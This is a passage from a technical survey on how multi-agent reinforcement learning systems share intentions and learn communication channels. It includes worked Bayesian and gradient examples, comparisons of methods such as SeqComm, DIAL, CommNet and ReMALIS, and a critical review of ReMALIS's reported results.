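Even with better prediction, sharing forecasts can fail to coordinate agents, because each agent's plan depends on what it expects the others to do. Two agents that both announce a move to the left may both switch to the right, much as the identical language-model agents collided without messages. In one episode that Kim and colleagues describe, two predators initially planned to move left and only one changed its plan after the first exchange, but the method does not guarantee that outcome.

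Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication*, avoid the problem by having agents decide in turn. In the first phase of their method, SeqComm, the agents share encoded observations, and each uses a learned model to estimate the team's reward if it decided first. The agent with the highest estimate goes first, and the team fills the remaining places in the same way. In the second phase, each agent in turn chooses its action and sends it to those that have not yet decided. Later agents therefore know the earlier ones' real actions and do not need to forecast them. All the agents then act at the same time.

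SeqComm scored highest in three tasks where agents could not see one another. Intention Sharing beat a team without messages but did worst of the methods with them, which Ding and colleagues attribute to circular plans. The comparison is not quite fair to Intention Sharing, because they ran it on MADDPG but built SeqComm and TarMAC on the newer MAPPO. Better evidence comes from versions of SeqComm with a fixed or random order, which beat TarMAC in most tasks but did worse than SeqComm with its chosen order.

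Taking turns is slow because, after the first exchange, a team of n agents needs another n − 1 rounds of messages before any agent can act, though each message is short. Ding and colleagues consider the method most suitable for tasks such as power dispatch, where a delay matters little.

Agents can also settle on compatible actions without an order. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two agents that must swap ends in a narrow corridor with one side cell. At one point, either agent can go while the other waits. If each chooses independently at random, their actions are compatible only half the time, as with two targets. Exchanging action probabilities, as IntNet's vehicles do, would not break the tie, because each agent would learn only that the other is undecided. In three existing methods, agents exchange messages and then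 draw their actions separately, and they chose a compatible pair only about 50% of the time.

In the DMM method, agents exchange provisional choices. Each agent starts with random scores for its five possible actions and sends them to its neighbours. It then draws a provisional action, or "vote", and moves its scores a quarter of the way towards that vote. After four such rounds, it takes the action with the highest score. The two agents chose a compatible pair of actions 94.8% of the time with four rounds and 99.9% with 12.

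The agents learned this by imitating an expert, and during training the expert's action often replaced their own vote. When the researchers phased out this help before training ended, the rate fell back to about 50%. In mazes with more agents, success depended on sharing current scores. It dropped sharply when messages left them out, and about as much when agents kept sending their initial scores.

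### How far ahead to forecast

A forecast has to be long enough to affect a teammate's decision, which means four moves in the grid example. But a longer forecast is more likely to contain a mistake. If each predicted step were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a two-step forecast would be entirely right 81% of the time and a six-step forecast only 53%.

Designers have mostly chosen short forecasts. Kim and colleagues found that training was slower with forecasts of 7 steps than with 3 or 5, although all three lengths ended above the baseline. Parada and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 6 in lane merging and chose 2, because success fell and became more variable with longer forecasts. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, which found a large advantage for plan messages over one-bit messages, used three-step forecasts and compressed them into eight symbols. These lengths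 are not directly comparable, because a step covers a different amount of movement in each task.

The best length also depends on how the receiver uses the forecast. *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning* (Yang, Cao and Sartoretti, 2023) studies simulated robots that measure a quantity such as gas concentration across a square with sides of length 1. The robots share their measurements and keep changing their routes as the map improves. In a conventional method, each robot plans a path that takes account of the paths its teammates have shared, follows it for a distance of 0.2, and plans again.

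In the researchers' own method, each robot samples eight possible paths from its policy and fits a Gaussian distribution to the points on them. It sends only the mean and covariance of this distribution, which come to five different numbers in two dimensions. A neural network in each receiver learns how much to rely on this information. The table gives the uncertainty left in the map when three robots had each travelled a distance of 3, so lower is better:

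| What each robot shares | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned path (length 0.3–0.4, 0.6–0.7 or 0.9–1.0) | 16.90 | 55.95 | 151.59 |
| Gaussian fitted to the end points (3, 6 or 9 waypoints) | 11.55 | 12.53 | 12.61 |
| Gaussian fitted to all the points (3, 6 or 9 waypoints) | 9.65 | 8.43 | 8.92 |

Sharing longer planned paths made the conventional team perform much worse. Yang and colleagues explain that the robots often replan before they reach the later parts of a path, so their teammates avoid places that nobody will visit. This is probably only part of the explanation, because each robot in the long condition also had to choose among longer paths for itself, which may have led to poorer routes even without sharing.

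The learned receivers handled unreliable forecasts far better. With Gaussians fitted to all the points, they performed best with medium-length forecasts, even though these changed more between decisions than short ones. The difference in results between medium and long forecasts is smaller than the variation between trials, so the evidence for an exact best length is weak. The evidence that sharing intent helps is stronger, since the same kind of planner left an uncertainty of 13.39 without it.

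A Gaussian's spread shows how uncertain the sender is, but a Gaussian describes a sender with two distinct options badly. If half of the sampled paths in the grid example ended at A and half at B, the mean would lie midway between the targets, where the sender has no intention of going. Qiu and colleagues' four-part record avoids this by giving each sub-goal its own probability. A named goal also stays correct when the route changes. A warehouse robot that finds an aisle blocked has to replace its forecast, but it is still going to shelf 12.

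## Turning received messages into a belief about a teammate

The receiver has to work out what a message shows about its sender. In the two-target game with the 90% channel, this took one application of Bayes' rule, because there was only one message and the goal never changed. Over a longer task, teammates send many messages and may switch goals from one message to the next.

Suppose the sender's goal is A or B with equal probability. It sends 0 with probability 0.9 if the goal is A and 0.2 if the goal is B, and otherwise it sends 1. After a single message 0, the receiver's belief in A is

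(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

After a single message 1, the same calculation gives (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.11.

Now let the goal switch with probability 0.1 before each new message. If the receiver gets a second 0, it updates its belief in two steps:

1. It carries the old belief forward. The goal is A now if it was A and stayed, or was B and switched, which has probability 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 ≈ 0.75.
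2. It applies Bayes' rule to this new starting point: (0.9 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.93.

For any set of goals, the rule is

bₜ(g′) ∝ P(mₜ | g′) × Σ_g P(g′ | g) bₜ₋₁(g)

The sum carries the belief forward, and the first factor takes account of the new message. The table compares this rule with a receiver that uses only the latest message:

| Messages so far | Belief in A, with memory | Belief in A, latest message only |
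|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0, 0 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 0, 1 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 1, 0 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.39 | 0.82 |

In the last row, memory changes the decision. The receiver with memory believes that the sender's goal is probably still B, so it goes to A and succeeds 61% of the time, while the receiver without memory goes to B and succeeds 39% of the time. The receiver also needs to know the order of the messages, not just how many of each it received, because "0, 1" and "1, 0" lead to different beliefs. If the goal never switched, both orders would give a belief of 0.36.

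The receiver can store its belief instead of the old messages. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) describes the belief as a sufficient statistic, which means that an agent can act as well with the belief as with the whole history. But calculating the belief exactly requires the probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A receiver in training rarely knows them, and the first two change whenever the sender learns to write its messages differently.

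### A recurrent encoder

The usual substitute is a *recurrent encoder*, a neural network that reads messages one after another and keeps a running summary of them as a list of numbers called the hidden state, hₜ. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that the network computes hₜ from hₜ₋₁ and the new input, just as the exact rule computes bₜ from bₜ₋₁ and the new input.

A common design is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. For a message mₜ, it computes

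zₜ = sigmoid(W_z mₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + c_z)

rₜ = sigmoid(W_r mₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + c_r)

h̃ₜ = tanh(W mₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + c)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Training sets the matrices W and U and the constants c. The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The update gate zₜ determines how much of the old state the unit discards and how much of the candidate h̃ₜ it adds. The reset gate rₜ determines how much the candidate depends on the old state, and when rₜ is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the new message.

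A GRU with a single hidden number can approximate the exact rule in the A/B example. If the receiver stores its belief as log-odds, log(b / (1 − b)), Bayes' rule becomes addition. A message 0 adds log 4.5 = 1.50, and a message 1 subtracts log 8 = 2.08. Because the goal may have switched, the old log-odds shrink before each addition. After the first 0, for example, they shrink from 1.50 to 1.12 before the next message is added.

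In this example, the hidden number h is one tenth of the log-odds, z is 0.25, and the candidate is 0.6 for a message 0 and −0.83 for a message 1. The first 0 gives h = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The second gives h = 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.26, so the log-odds are 2.6 and the belief is 0.93.

This fixed gate is less accurate after "1, 1, 0", where it gives 0.23 instead of the exact belief of 0.39. The error arises because a possible switch should shrink an extreme belief more than a moderate one. A trained unit can correct this because zₜ depends on the old state as well as the message, so it can be larger when the belief is extreme. Outside teams, *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information* (2025) uses the same approach, with a GRU that approximates the probabilities of the hidden regimes behind a price signal.

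The hidden state is not yet a belief about an intention. To get one, a designer can add an output layer for each part of Qiu and colleagues' record that the receiver needs:

- the goal: b(γ) = softmax(V_γ hₜ)
- the next sub-goal: b(σ) = softmax(V_σ hₜ)
- the teammate wanted for sub-goal σ: b(δ | σ) = softmax(V_δ [hₜ, e_σ])

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and e_σ is a learned vector that identifies the sub-goal. Separate outputs keep the network small, but they cannot represent which sub-goals go with which goals. A receiver that is undecided between A and B would give each goal and each sub-goal probability 0.5, which does not rule out a sender whose goal is A but which will cover B next. The designer can fix this by making the goal an input to the sub-goal output, just as e_σ is an input to the last output.

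Physical robots may need beliefs about more than a teammate's goal. In *Where Do You Mean?* (2026), each robot keeps separate beliefs about where things are, the status of teammates and handoffs, and what each message recipient may already know. It also estimates how likely actions such as grasping and handing over are to succeed, and revises those estimates after each attempt.

### Training the outputs on true intentions

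If the training algorithm can look up each sender's real intention, it can use that intention as a label. With stars marking the true values, the loss for one message is

L = −log b(γ\*) − log b(σ\*) − log b(δ\* | σ\*)

This loss, called cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are accurate. In the A/B example, 82% of first messages that are 0 come from senders with goal A. If the network always responds to such a message with belief q in A, its average loss for the goal is −0.82 log q − 0.18 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.82. With enough examples from a sender that has stopped changing, the network therefore approaches the exact belief without being given the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2.

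Centralised training can readily use the labels, and the agents don't need them afterwards. ToM2C trains its goal inference this way. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) starts from a list of predefined intentions, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked. Its network gives each intention its own probability of being active, and the environment supplies the correct labels. The network takes observations as input, but the same outputs and loss would work for messages.

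How the belief connects to the policy can matter as much as the labels. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called PIP. Their agents cook with unfamiliar partners in a kitchen where each can see only a 7 × 7 area. PIP uses the partner's behaviour instead of messages, but its belief network is a recurrent encoder trained with the partner's true positions and future actions as labels.

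The belief network has its own hidden state, and the reward cannot change it. The policy receives this state as an extra input, along with a number for how uncertain the estimate of the partner's location is. PIP also has a second component, which produces more varied simulated partners for training. The rewards in the most open kitchen were:

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a method called GAMMA) | 163.3 |
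| Baseline with a larger policy network | 145.8 |
| Baseline with prediction outputs attached to the policy network | 88.7 |
| Baseline with a separate belief network | 183.1 |
| Baseline with more varied partners | 181.6 |
| PIP, with both components | 249.0 |

Attaching the outputs to the policy's own network almost halved the reward. A likely reason is that prediction and action then compete for the same hidden state, although these outputs also had slightly different targets from PIP's. The separate network on its own raised the reward by 20 points, not much more than the standard errors of 11 and 12. Its benefit was much clearer among agents trained with the more varied partners, where it added 67 points. When the researchers replaced the belief input with zeros, PIP's reward fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view.

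Yang, Jeong and colleagues note that intention labels may be expensive or impossible to collect outside a simulator. An output trained on a list of intentions can also recognise only the intentions on that list.

### What a hidden state contains without labels

Many systems leave out the labelled outputs and pass hₜ straight to the policy, so only the reward shapes hₜ. The vector may contain a belief about the teammate, but training doesn't require it to.

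Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information about the belief a recurrent network's hidden state contains, using single-agent tasks where they could calculate or closely approximate the exact belief. In one task, a sign at the start of a 50-step corridor shows which way to turn at the end. They trained several types of recurrent network to estimate action values and regularly estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, which rose along with the return. The maximum possible was 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 earned the maximum return.

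As training went on, the networks' hidden states kept the information needed to choose the best action and lost information about added variables that had no effect on it. For a team, this suggests that hₜ will keep information about a teammate's goal only as far as it helps the receiver earn reward.

*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also raises the concern that training might discard information about teammates, since it may have no direct effect on an agent's own reward, even though the agent needs it to decide what to communicate. To prevent this, the method adds a decoder that predicts every agent's future reward and movement from the hidden state. The agents don't need the decoder after training.

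Even high mutual information does not mean that the hidden state works like a belief. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) found that they could recover the exact belief from an untrained recurrent layer. Such a layer holds a jumbled record of all its inputs, and a powerful enough decoder can extract the belief from it.

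They therefore also tried to predict the network's hidden state from the belief. This fails if the network distinguishes between histories that lead to the same belief. The predictions were poor for networks trained only on reward, even in tasks where those networks earned nearly the best possible return. Networks that learned to predict their next observation and reward had states much closer to the exact belief.

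The difference affected behaviour in harder tasks. In one, an agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger. It can give up some reward to hear a noisy clue, and the tiger may move in the meantime, much as the sender's goal may change in the A/B example. With the least reliable clues, only the predictive networks came close to the best possible return. In another test, agents trained on clues that were right 70% of the time were switched to clues that were right 80% of the time. The predictive networks scored −15.9, compared with −25.6 for those trained only on reward. These are all single-agent tasks, so they show what a recurrent network can learn from a fixed source of evidence, not from a sender that is also learning.

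### Learning from what happens next

Prediction is attractive because it needs no labels for intentions. Ye, Liu and Sengupta (2022), in *Learning to Infer Belief Embedded Communication*, applied it to messages in a method called Intention Embedded Communication. Each agent interprets messages with its own variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input into a short random vector z and then decode it. At each step:

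1. The encoder reads the messages cₜ from all teammates and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z.
2. The decoder uses z to predict xₜ₊₁, the next observation and reward.
3. Another network combines this prediction with the agent's hidden state to write the agent's next message.
4. A recurrent network updates the hidden state from the observation and the new message, and the policy uses this state to choose an action.

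The autoencoder's loss is

−E[log p(xₜ₊₁ | z)] + KL(q(z | cₜ) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the prediction is poor. The second measures how far the distribution over z is from a fixed Gaussian, and penalizing that distance limits how much information z can carry. The researchers train the policy separately, using the reward. Every 50 episodes, they retrain the autoencoders on recent data and then discard that data, because the messages' meanings change as the agents learn.

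Despite its name, the module does not compute a probability for each possible intention. In the grid example, the next observation is the same for both goals until the sender turns, so predicting it does not require the encoder to distinguish the goals before then. The paper is also inconsistent about whose future the module predicts. Its introduction refers to the receiver's own next observation and reward, but its algorithm stores those of the other agents.

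Ye and colleagues tested the method on predator-prey, traffic junction and a foraging game. On the simplest predator-prey map, two predators must both reach the prey on a 5 × 5 grid, and neither can see beyond its own square. Their agents learned this with about half as many interactions as MADDPG, the next best method. None of the comparison methods sends messages, so this advantage may come from communication in general.

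The ablation tests are more informative. On the same map, performance fell by 60% without any messages, 38% without the belief module, and 30% when messages left out the sender's hidden state. The 38% drop is the best evidence that the module is useful, although removing the module also removes its predictions from the messages. No experiment measured whether z identified a teammate's plan, and the predators had no private goals because they always chased the same prey.

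Actions can also provide the training signal. Cope and McBurney gave each goal location its own arbitrary message, then trained a decoder to guess the location from agents' messages and actions. The loss compared predicted actions with real ones. Even some of the decoder's wrong guesses showed that it had found similarities between messages. The network q in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* also learns from senders' actions, but the policy never uses q's predictions as a belief.

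### Reading free text

Messages from people and language models are not limited to a few symbols. "Stay away from the left side" and "keep right, it's dangerous over there" give much the same advice, so a receiver should respond to both in the same way. A language model could interpret them but may be too slow for an agent that has to act many times a second.

Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues describe a faster encoder in *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, from the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). A language model first writes many versions of each message the agent might receive. Sentence-BERT, an existing network, turns each sentence into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a variational autoencoder learns to compress this list. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning, with the compressed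 message added to its observation. Once trained, it can read new messages without calling the language model.

Two single-agent tasks tested the encoder on messages with new wording. In Lunar Lander, the agent must land a spacecraft without entering danger zones it cannot see, and the messages describe where the zones are. In Merge, the agent drives on a motorway, and the messages give the side from which another vehicle will join.

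| Task | Numbers per compressed message | Reward with messages | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 2 | −3.36 | −7.40 |
| Merge | 32 | 18.17 | 13.98 |

Both improvements are statistically significant. They show that a small policy can use sentences it has never read before, but not that it can infer a teammate's intention. The sender is a fixed program with no plan of its own, and its hazard reports are always correct. Srikanth and colleagues leave the study of wrong or misleading messages, and of agents that write to each other, to future work.

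The encoder also learns to reconstruct sentences before it has any information about the task. It may therefore use its few numbers to encode differences in style and lose the difference between "left" and "right". Results still improved here, but an encoder for intentions would be safer if it were also trained to predict labelled goals.

### ReMALIS

ReMALIS, the framework in which Qiu and colleagues define the four-part record, is one of the few designs with an explicit belief about a teammate's whole intention. Its three main modules are a planning module that predicts the next sub-goal, a grounding module that links the plan's words to things in the environment, and a team of seven specialised agents that carries out the work. A language model infers each agent's intention from that agent's state and earlier feedback, and the framework turns the intention into messages for particular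 teammates.

When agent i receives a message from agent j, it encodes the message and passes the result through a recurrent network f with parameters Λ:

bᵢ(Iⱼ | mᵢⱼ) = f_Λ(Encoder(mᵢⱼ))

This network is a GRU with four layers of 256 units, which comes to about 1.6 million weights if its input has the same width. That is tiny beside the language model, which the paper describes as having 7 billion. Training looks for the parameters that maximise the *coordination reward* R_c:

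Λ\* = arg max_Λ E_{I, m ∼ f_Λ}[R_c(I, m)]

Qiu and colleagues report that sharing intentions greatly improves coordination:

| Method | Aligned sub-tasks: easy | Medium | Hard | Coordination time: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 31% | 23% | 17% | 592 ms | 873 ms | 1198 ms |
| FireAct, the best earlier method listed | 58% | 47% | 37% | 382 ms | 569 ms | 745 ms |
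| Basic propagation | 68% | 53% | 41% | 314 ms | 512 ms | 691 ms |
| Selective propagation | 79% | 62% | 51% | 279 ms | 438 ms | 602 ms |
| Full intention sharing | 91% | 71% | 62% | 248 ms | 386 ms | 521 ms |

On hard tasks, full sharing raises the percentage of aligned sub-tasks from 17% to 62% and cuts coordination time by 57%. These figures are among the strongest results for intention sharing between language models if they are reliable, but the paper has serious problems in its method, data and reporting.

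### Problems with the method

The paper gives no formula for R_c. It describes R_c as a function of the intention and the message, not the receiver's belief. The belief is also absent from the formulas for planning, grounding and choosing actions, so the equations don't show how a better belief would improve coordination.

No loss compares the belief with the sender's true intention either, and reward alone cannot guarantee that the two match. In the two-target game, a receiver could have its labels reversed, so that message 0 gives it a belief of 0.82 in B. If its policy is to go to the *more* probable target, it goes to B, as does a receiver that has the correct belief and goes to the less probable target. Both earn the same reward, although the first is wrong about the sender's goal.

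As written, the objective also draws the intentions and the messages from f_Λ, the network that is supposed to interpret them. If training can influence which intentions occur, it can make the problem easier without improving communication. In the two-target game, it could make A the sender's goal every time. A receiver that always goes to B would then earn the maximum reward without reading the messages.

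The belief also depends on a single message, mᵢⱼ. A GRU can carry information from earlier messages, but neither the formula nor the pseudocode passes a hidden state from one message to the next. Without that state, the receiver behaves like the one in the right-hand column of the first table, whose belief is 0.82 after every message 0. The paper also does not describe an output for the goal, the sub-goals or the assignments, so it is unclear how the network could output probabilities for a whole record.

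### Problems with the data and the results

The experiments use two datasets. One contains 100,000 traffic scenarios, each labelled as smooth, congested or jammed. The other contains more than 500,000 examples of web tasks such as booking a flight, taken from records of people using chatbots, assistants and websites. A system can classify a traffic scenario without teammates, let alone teammates with private goals. The paper also describes its traffic levels as road networks with changing arrival rates, which would suit a simulation of traffic control better than labelled examples. It does not explain how the agents interacted with either dataset or how their actions earned reward.

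The coordination results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Qiu and colleagues do not define an aligned sub-task, explain how they measured coordination time, or describe how basic, selective and full sharing differ. They do not report the number of runs or any measure of variation. Their comparison also includes ReAct and AgentLM, which they elsewhere call single-agent methods, and it is unclear what such a method would coordinate with.

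Several claims in the text do not match the paper's own tables:

| Claim in the text | Figures in the tables |
|---|---|
| ReMALIS scores 55.37% on all web tasks, and LUMOS 51.49% | These are scores for the hardest traffic level; on all web tasks they score 21.42% and 19.53% |
| ReMALIS scores 21.42% on hard web tasks, and GPT-3.5 17.36% | These are scores for all web tasks; on hard ones they score 38.37% and 32.45% |
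| Sharing saves 138 ms on easy tasks | 592 − 248 = 344 ms |
| Removing intention propagation costs over 6% on both datasets | Adding it gains 4.8 points on traffic and 3.8 on web tasks |

The first error makes the method look better than it is. On the hardest traffic level, the closest competitor is LToS, not LUMOS, and ReMALIS leads it by only 0.56 points. However, the text may be right and the table wrong. Another table gives ReMALIS 55.4% on web tasks, which agrees with the text. Also, the score for "all" web tasks is lower than the score for hard ones, which is impossible if "all" simply combines the easy, medium and hard tasks.

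The last row of the table matters most because it concerns the value of sharing intentions. On traffic, a single agent scores 42.5%, "intention propagation" 47.3%, and the full system 58.7%. These results can be read in two ways, neither of which gives a figure close to 6. If each row adds a component, intention propagation accounts for 4.8 of the 16.2 points gained. If each row instead shows the full system with one component removed, removing intention propagation loses 11.4 points on traffic and 12.7 on web tasks.

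The listed size of the language model is also wrong. The paper's settings table gives it 7 billion weights in 12 layers of width 768. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so those layers would have 12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 85 million, and adding a vocabulary would still leave the total far below 7 billion. The same table lists GPT-3.5 with 175 billion weights in 48 layers of width 1,024, which would hold about 0.6 billion. These settings cannot describe the models in the experiments, so other researchers could not use them to repeat the work.

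The reported gains are therefore weak evidence that sharing intentions helps, and no evidence that the receivers' beliefs are accurate. The idea is easy to repair because ReMALIS already writes each intention as an explicit record, so the true Iⱼ would be available for every message during training. The designers could carry the hidden state from one message to the next and add λ log bᵢ(Iⱼ | all messages so far) to the objective, where λ weights accurate beliefs relative to reward. The average of this logarithm on new episodes would then measure how accurately the receivers infer their teammates' intentions.

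## Training the channel on the team's reward

A message affects the reward only through the receiver's action, so training has to connect the reward to the sender's network through that action. If the message is a continuous number, training can make this connection with the chain rule. If the sender samples its message from a set of symbols, the training algorithm can treat the message as another action and make it more probable after a good result.

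### Following the gradient through the message

Suppose a sender with parameters θ computes a continuous message m from what it knows. The receiver's network takes m as an input and has a loss L, which falls as its actions earn more. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂m) × (∂m/∂θ)

The receiver's network supplies ∂L/∂m, which measures how the receiver's loss would change if the message changed slightly. The sender's network supplies ∂m/∂θ, which measures how the sender's parameters affect the message. If several teammates receive the message, their values of ∂L/∂m add up.

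In the two-target game, let the sender send m = w if its goal is A and m = −w if its goal is B. The receiver goes to B with probability sigmoid(m). With w = 0.2, the team succeeds 55% of the time. The receiver learns by REINFORCE and subtracts a baseline of 0.5 from the return G, so its loss is −(G − 0.5) log π(a | m). If the goal is A and the step size is 1, there are two possible updates:

- The receiver goes to B and the team earns 1. Then −∂L/∂m = 0.5 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.225, and w rises to 0.425.
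- The receiver goes to A and the team earns 0. Then −∂L/∂m = −0.5 × (−0.55) = 0.275, and w rises to 0.475.

The sender improves after both successes and failures, because even a failure shows which change to the message would have made the mistake less likely. The team's success rate rises to 60% or 62%.

### Raising the probability of messages that work

This method fails for sampled symbols, because a symbol cannot change by a small amount. Let p(m) be the probability that the sender chooses message m, and R(m) the expected return afterwards. The expected return is then J = Σ p(m) R(m). Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

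∇J = Σ ∇p(m) R(m) = Σ p(m) ∇log p(m) R(m) = E[G ∇log p(m)]

This is the *score-function estimator*, and it gives the same REINFORCE rule for messages as for actions. Subtracting a baseline b leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so Σ p(m) ∇log p(m) = 0. The update is

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇log p(m)

Messages followed by an above-average return become more probable.

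Now let the sender in the example choose between the symbols +1 and −1, with the same receiver as before. It sends +1 for A, and −1 for B, with probability sigmoid(u). With u = 0.2, this probability is 0.55. After +1, the receiver goes to B 73% of the time. If the goal is A and the sender chooses +1, the derivative of log p(m) is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45:

- If the team succeeds, u rises by 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, to 0.425.
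- If it fails, u falls by 0.225, to −0.025, although the sender chose the better symbol.

The table covers all the possible outcomes of one episode, including those where the sender chooses −1:

| | Continuous message | Sampled symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the sender's parameter | 0.248 | 0.114 |
| Standard deviation of the change | 0.025 | 0.221 |
| Updates in the wrong direction | 0% | 27% |

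The sender with symbols would have to average over about 370 episodes to get an update with the same relative error as the continuous sender gets from one episode. The exact ratio depends on the receiver and the baseline.

The score-function estimator is noisy but unbiased. The gradient through the message is also unbiased here if the agents actually exchange continuous numbers. If the real link carries only bits, the algorithm trains a different channel from the one the team will use.

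The two methods also differ in what the agents must share during training. The gradient method requires each receiver to pass ∂L/∂m back to the sender, which is easy in a simulator that holds all the networks. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents connected this way as a single large network. The score-function estimator needs only the common reward, so the agents can learn separately. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), for example, a speaker and a listener each learn from the game's reward alone and treat the other as part of the environment.

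### RIAL and DIAL

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced one method that relies on reward and another that passes gradients between agents. In the first, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent estimates a value for every possible message and action, and usually picks the message and action with the highest values. Agents learn these values by Q-learning, not by the score-function estimator, but the sender still gets no feedback from the receiver except the reward.

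DIAL, or differentiable inter-agent learning, passes gradients from receiver to sender. Its agents must send single bits once they are in use, so the channel works in two ways:

- in training, m̂ = sigmoid(m + noise), where the noise has a standard deviation of 2;
- in use, m̂ = 1 if m > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Without noise, a sender could pack many details into one real number, and the threshold would destroy them. With noise, a message of 0.2 falls below zero 46% of the time, but a message of 4 does so only 2% of the time. The sender therefore learns to use large positive and negative values, which the threshold preserves.

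The main test was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day, a randomly chosen prisoner visits a room with a light switch, sees its position and may change it. The switch's position is a one-bit message to the next visitor. A visitor may also announce that everyone has now visited the room. The team earns 1 if this is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 if nobody announces anything.

With three prisoners, both methods learned an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL was faster. In DIAL's strategy, the switch recorded whether one or two prisoners had visited. With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all the agents used one set of network weights. Without shared weights, it did about as well as RIAL, and RIAL without shared weights did no better than a team that could not communicate. Much of DIAL's success therefore came from sharing weights.

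DIAL's advantage was clearer in a task where two agents each see a handwritten digit and must name the other's. They exchange one bit at a time over four steps and receive no reward until the end. DIAL with shared weights learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn. In DIAL, gradients can pass back through the chain of messages, so the final reward can improve what the agents send in earlier steps.

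Foerster and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler game whose reward is 1 or −1. Before the agents share a code, the reward averages zero whichever message the sender picks, and so does RIAL's learning signal. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so good and bad outcomes do not cancel. However, because DIAL's gradient comes from the error in the receiver's value estimates, it trains the sender to make the return easier to predict, which is not quite the same as making it higher.

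### Training with real bits

There are other ways to get a gradient through a discrete message. The straight-through estimator sends a 0 or 1 during training but computes the gradient as if there were no threshold. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the random choice of a symbol with a smooth approximation. Its straight-through version sends a discrete symbol and uses the approximation only for the gradient. Straight-through gradients are biased because they are computed for a different function from the one that produced the message.

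Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared these methods within DIAL on several tasks:

- Five agents each receive a number from 0 to 255 and must say whether all the numbers match.
- A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go there.
- Ten agents compare numbers that are 0 or 1, but half the time the link flips one bit of a message.

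| Method | Matching numbers (maximum 5) | Speaker and listener | Unreliable link (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL's noisy unit | 4.60 | −22.3 | 9.90 |
| DIAL's noisy unit, hard bits in training | 4.67 | −30.0 | 9.91 |
| Straight-through estimator | 4.97 | −32.2 | 5.14 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 4.59 | −21.5 | 9.89 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 4.76 | −24.2 | 9.84 |

The plain straight-through estimator adds no noise, so receivers get consistent messages from the start. It came close to the maximum on the first task after 5,000 training iterations, when the other methods had barely begun to improve. But over the unreliable link, its senders used the same message for both numbers, and the team did little better than chance. It also did worst on the speaker-and-listener task, the only one of these tasks with a private goal. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise helps senders try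 out different messages. The best three results on the speaker-and-listener task are too close, given the variation between runs, to show which method is best.

### CommNet, TarMAC and IC3Net

Other researchers kept continuous messages in use as well as in training. In CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced, each agent receives the average of its teammates' hidden states:

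cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over all k ≠ j

REINFORCE trains the actions, and the gradient through c trains the messages. The researchers compared this with symbols trained by policy gradient. In their traffic junction, cars can see only nearby cars, and an episode fails if any two collide:

| Type of network | No messages | Sampled symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20.6% failed | 15.8% | 2.2% |
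| Simple recurrent | 19.5% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with gates | 9.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |

CommNet did much better with every network, but this may not be because of the gradient, since a vector of 50 numbers can also carry far more information than one symbol. CommNet was also tested on a game where five agents drawn from a pool of 500 must each pull a different lever. Its agents pulled 94% of the levers and agents without messages pulled 59%, but that baseline is weak, because five agents choosing at random would pull 67% on average.

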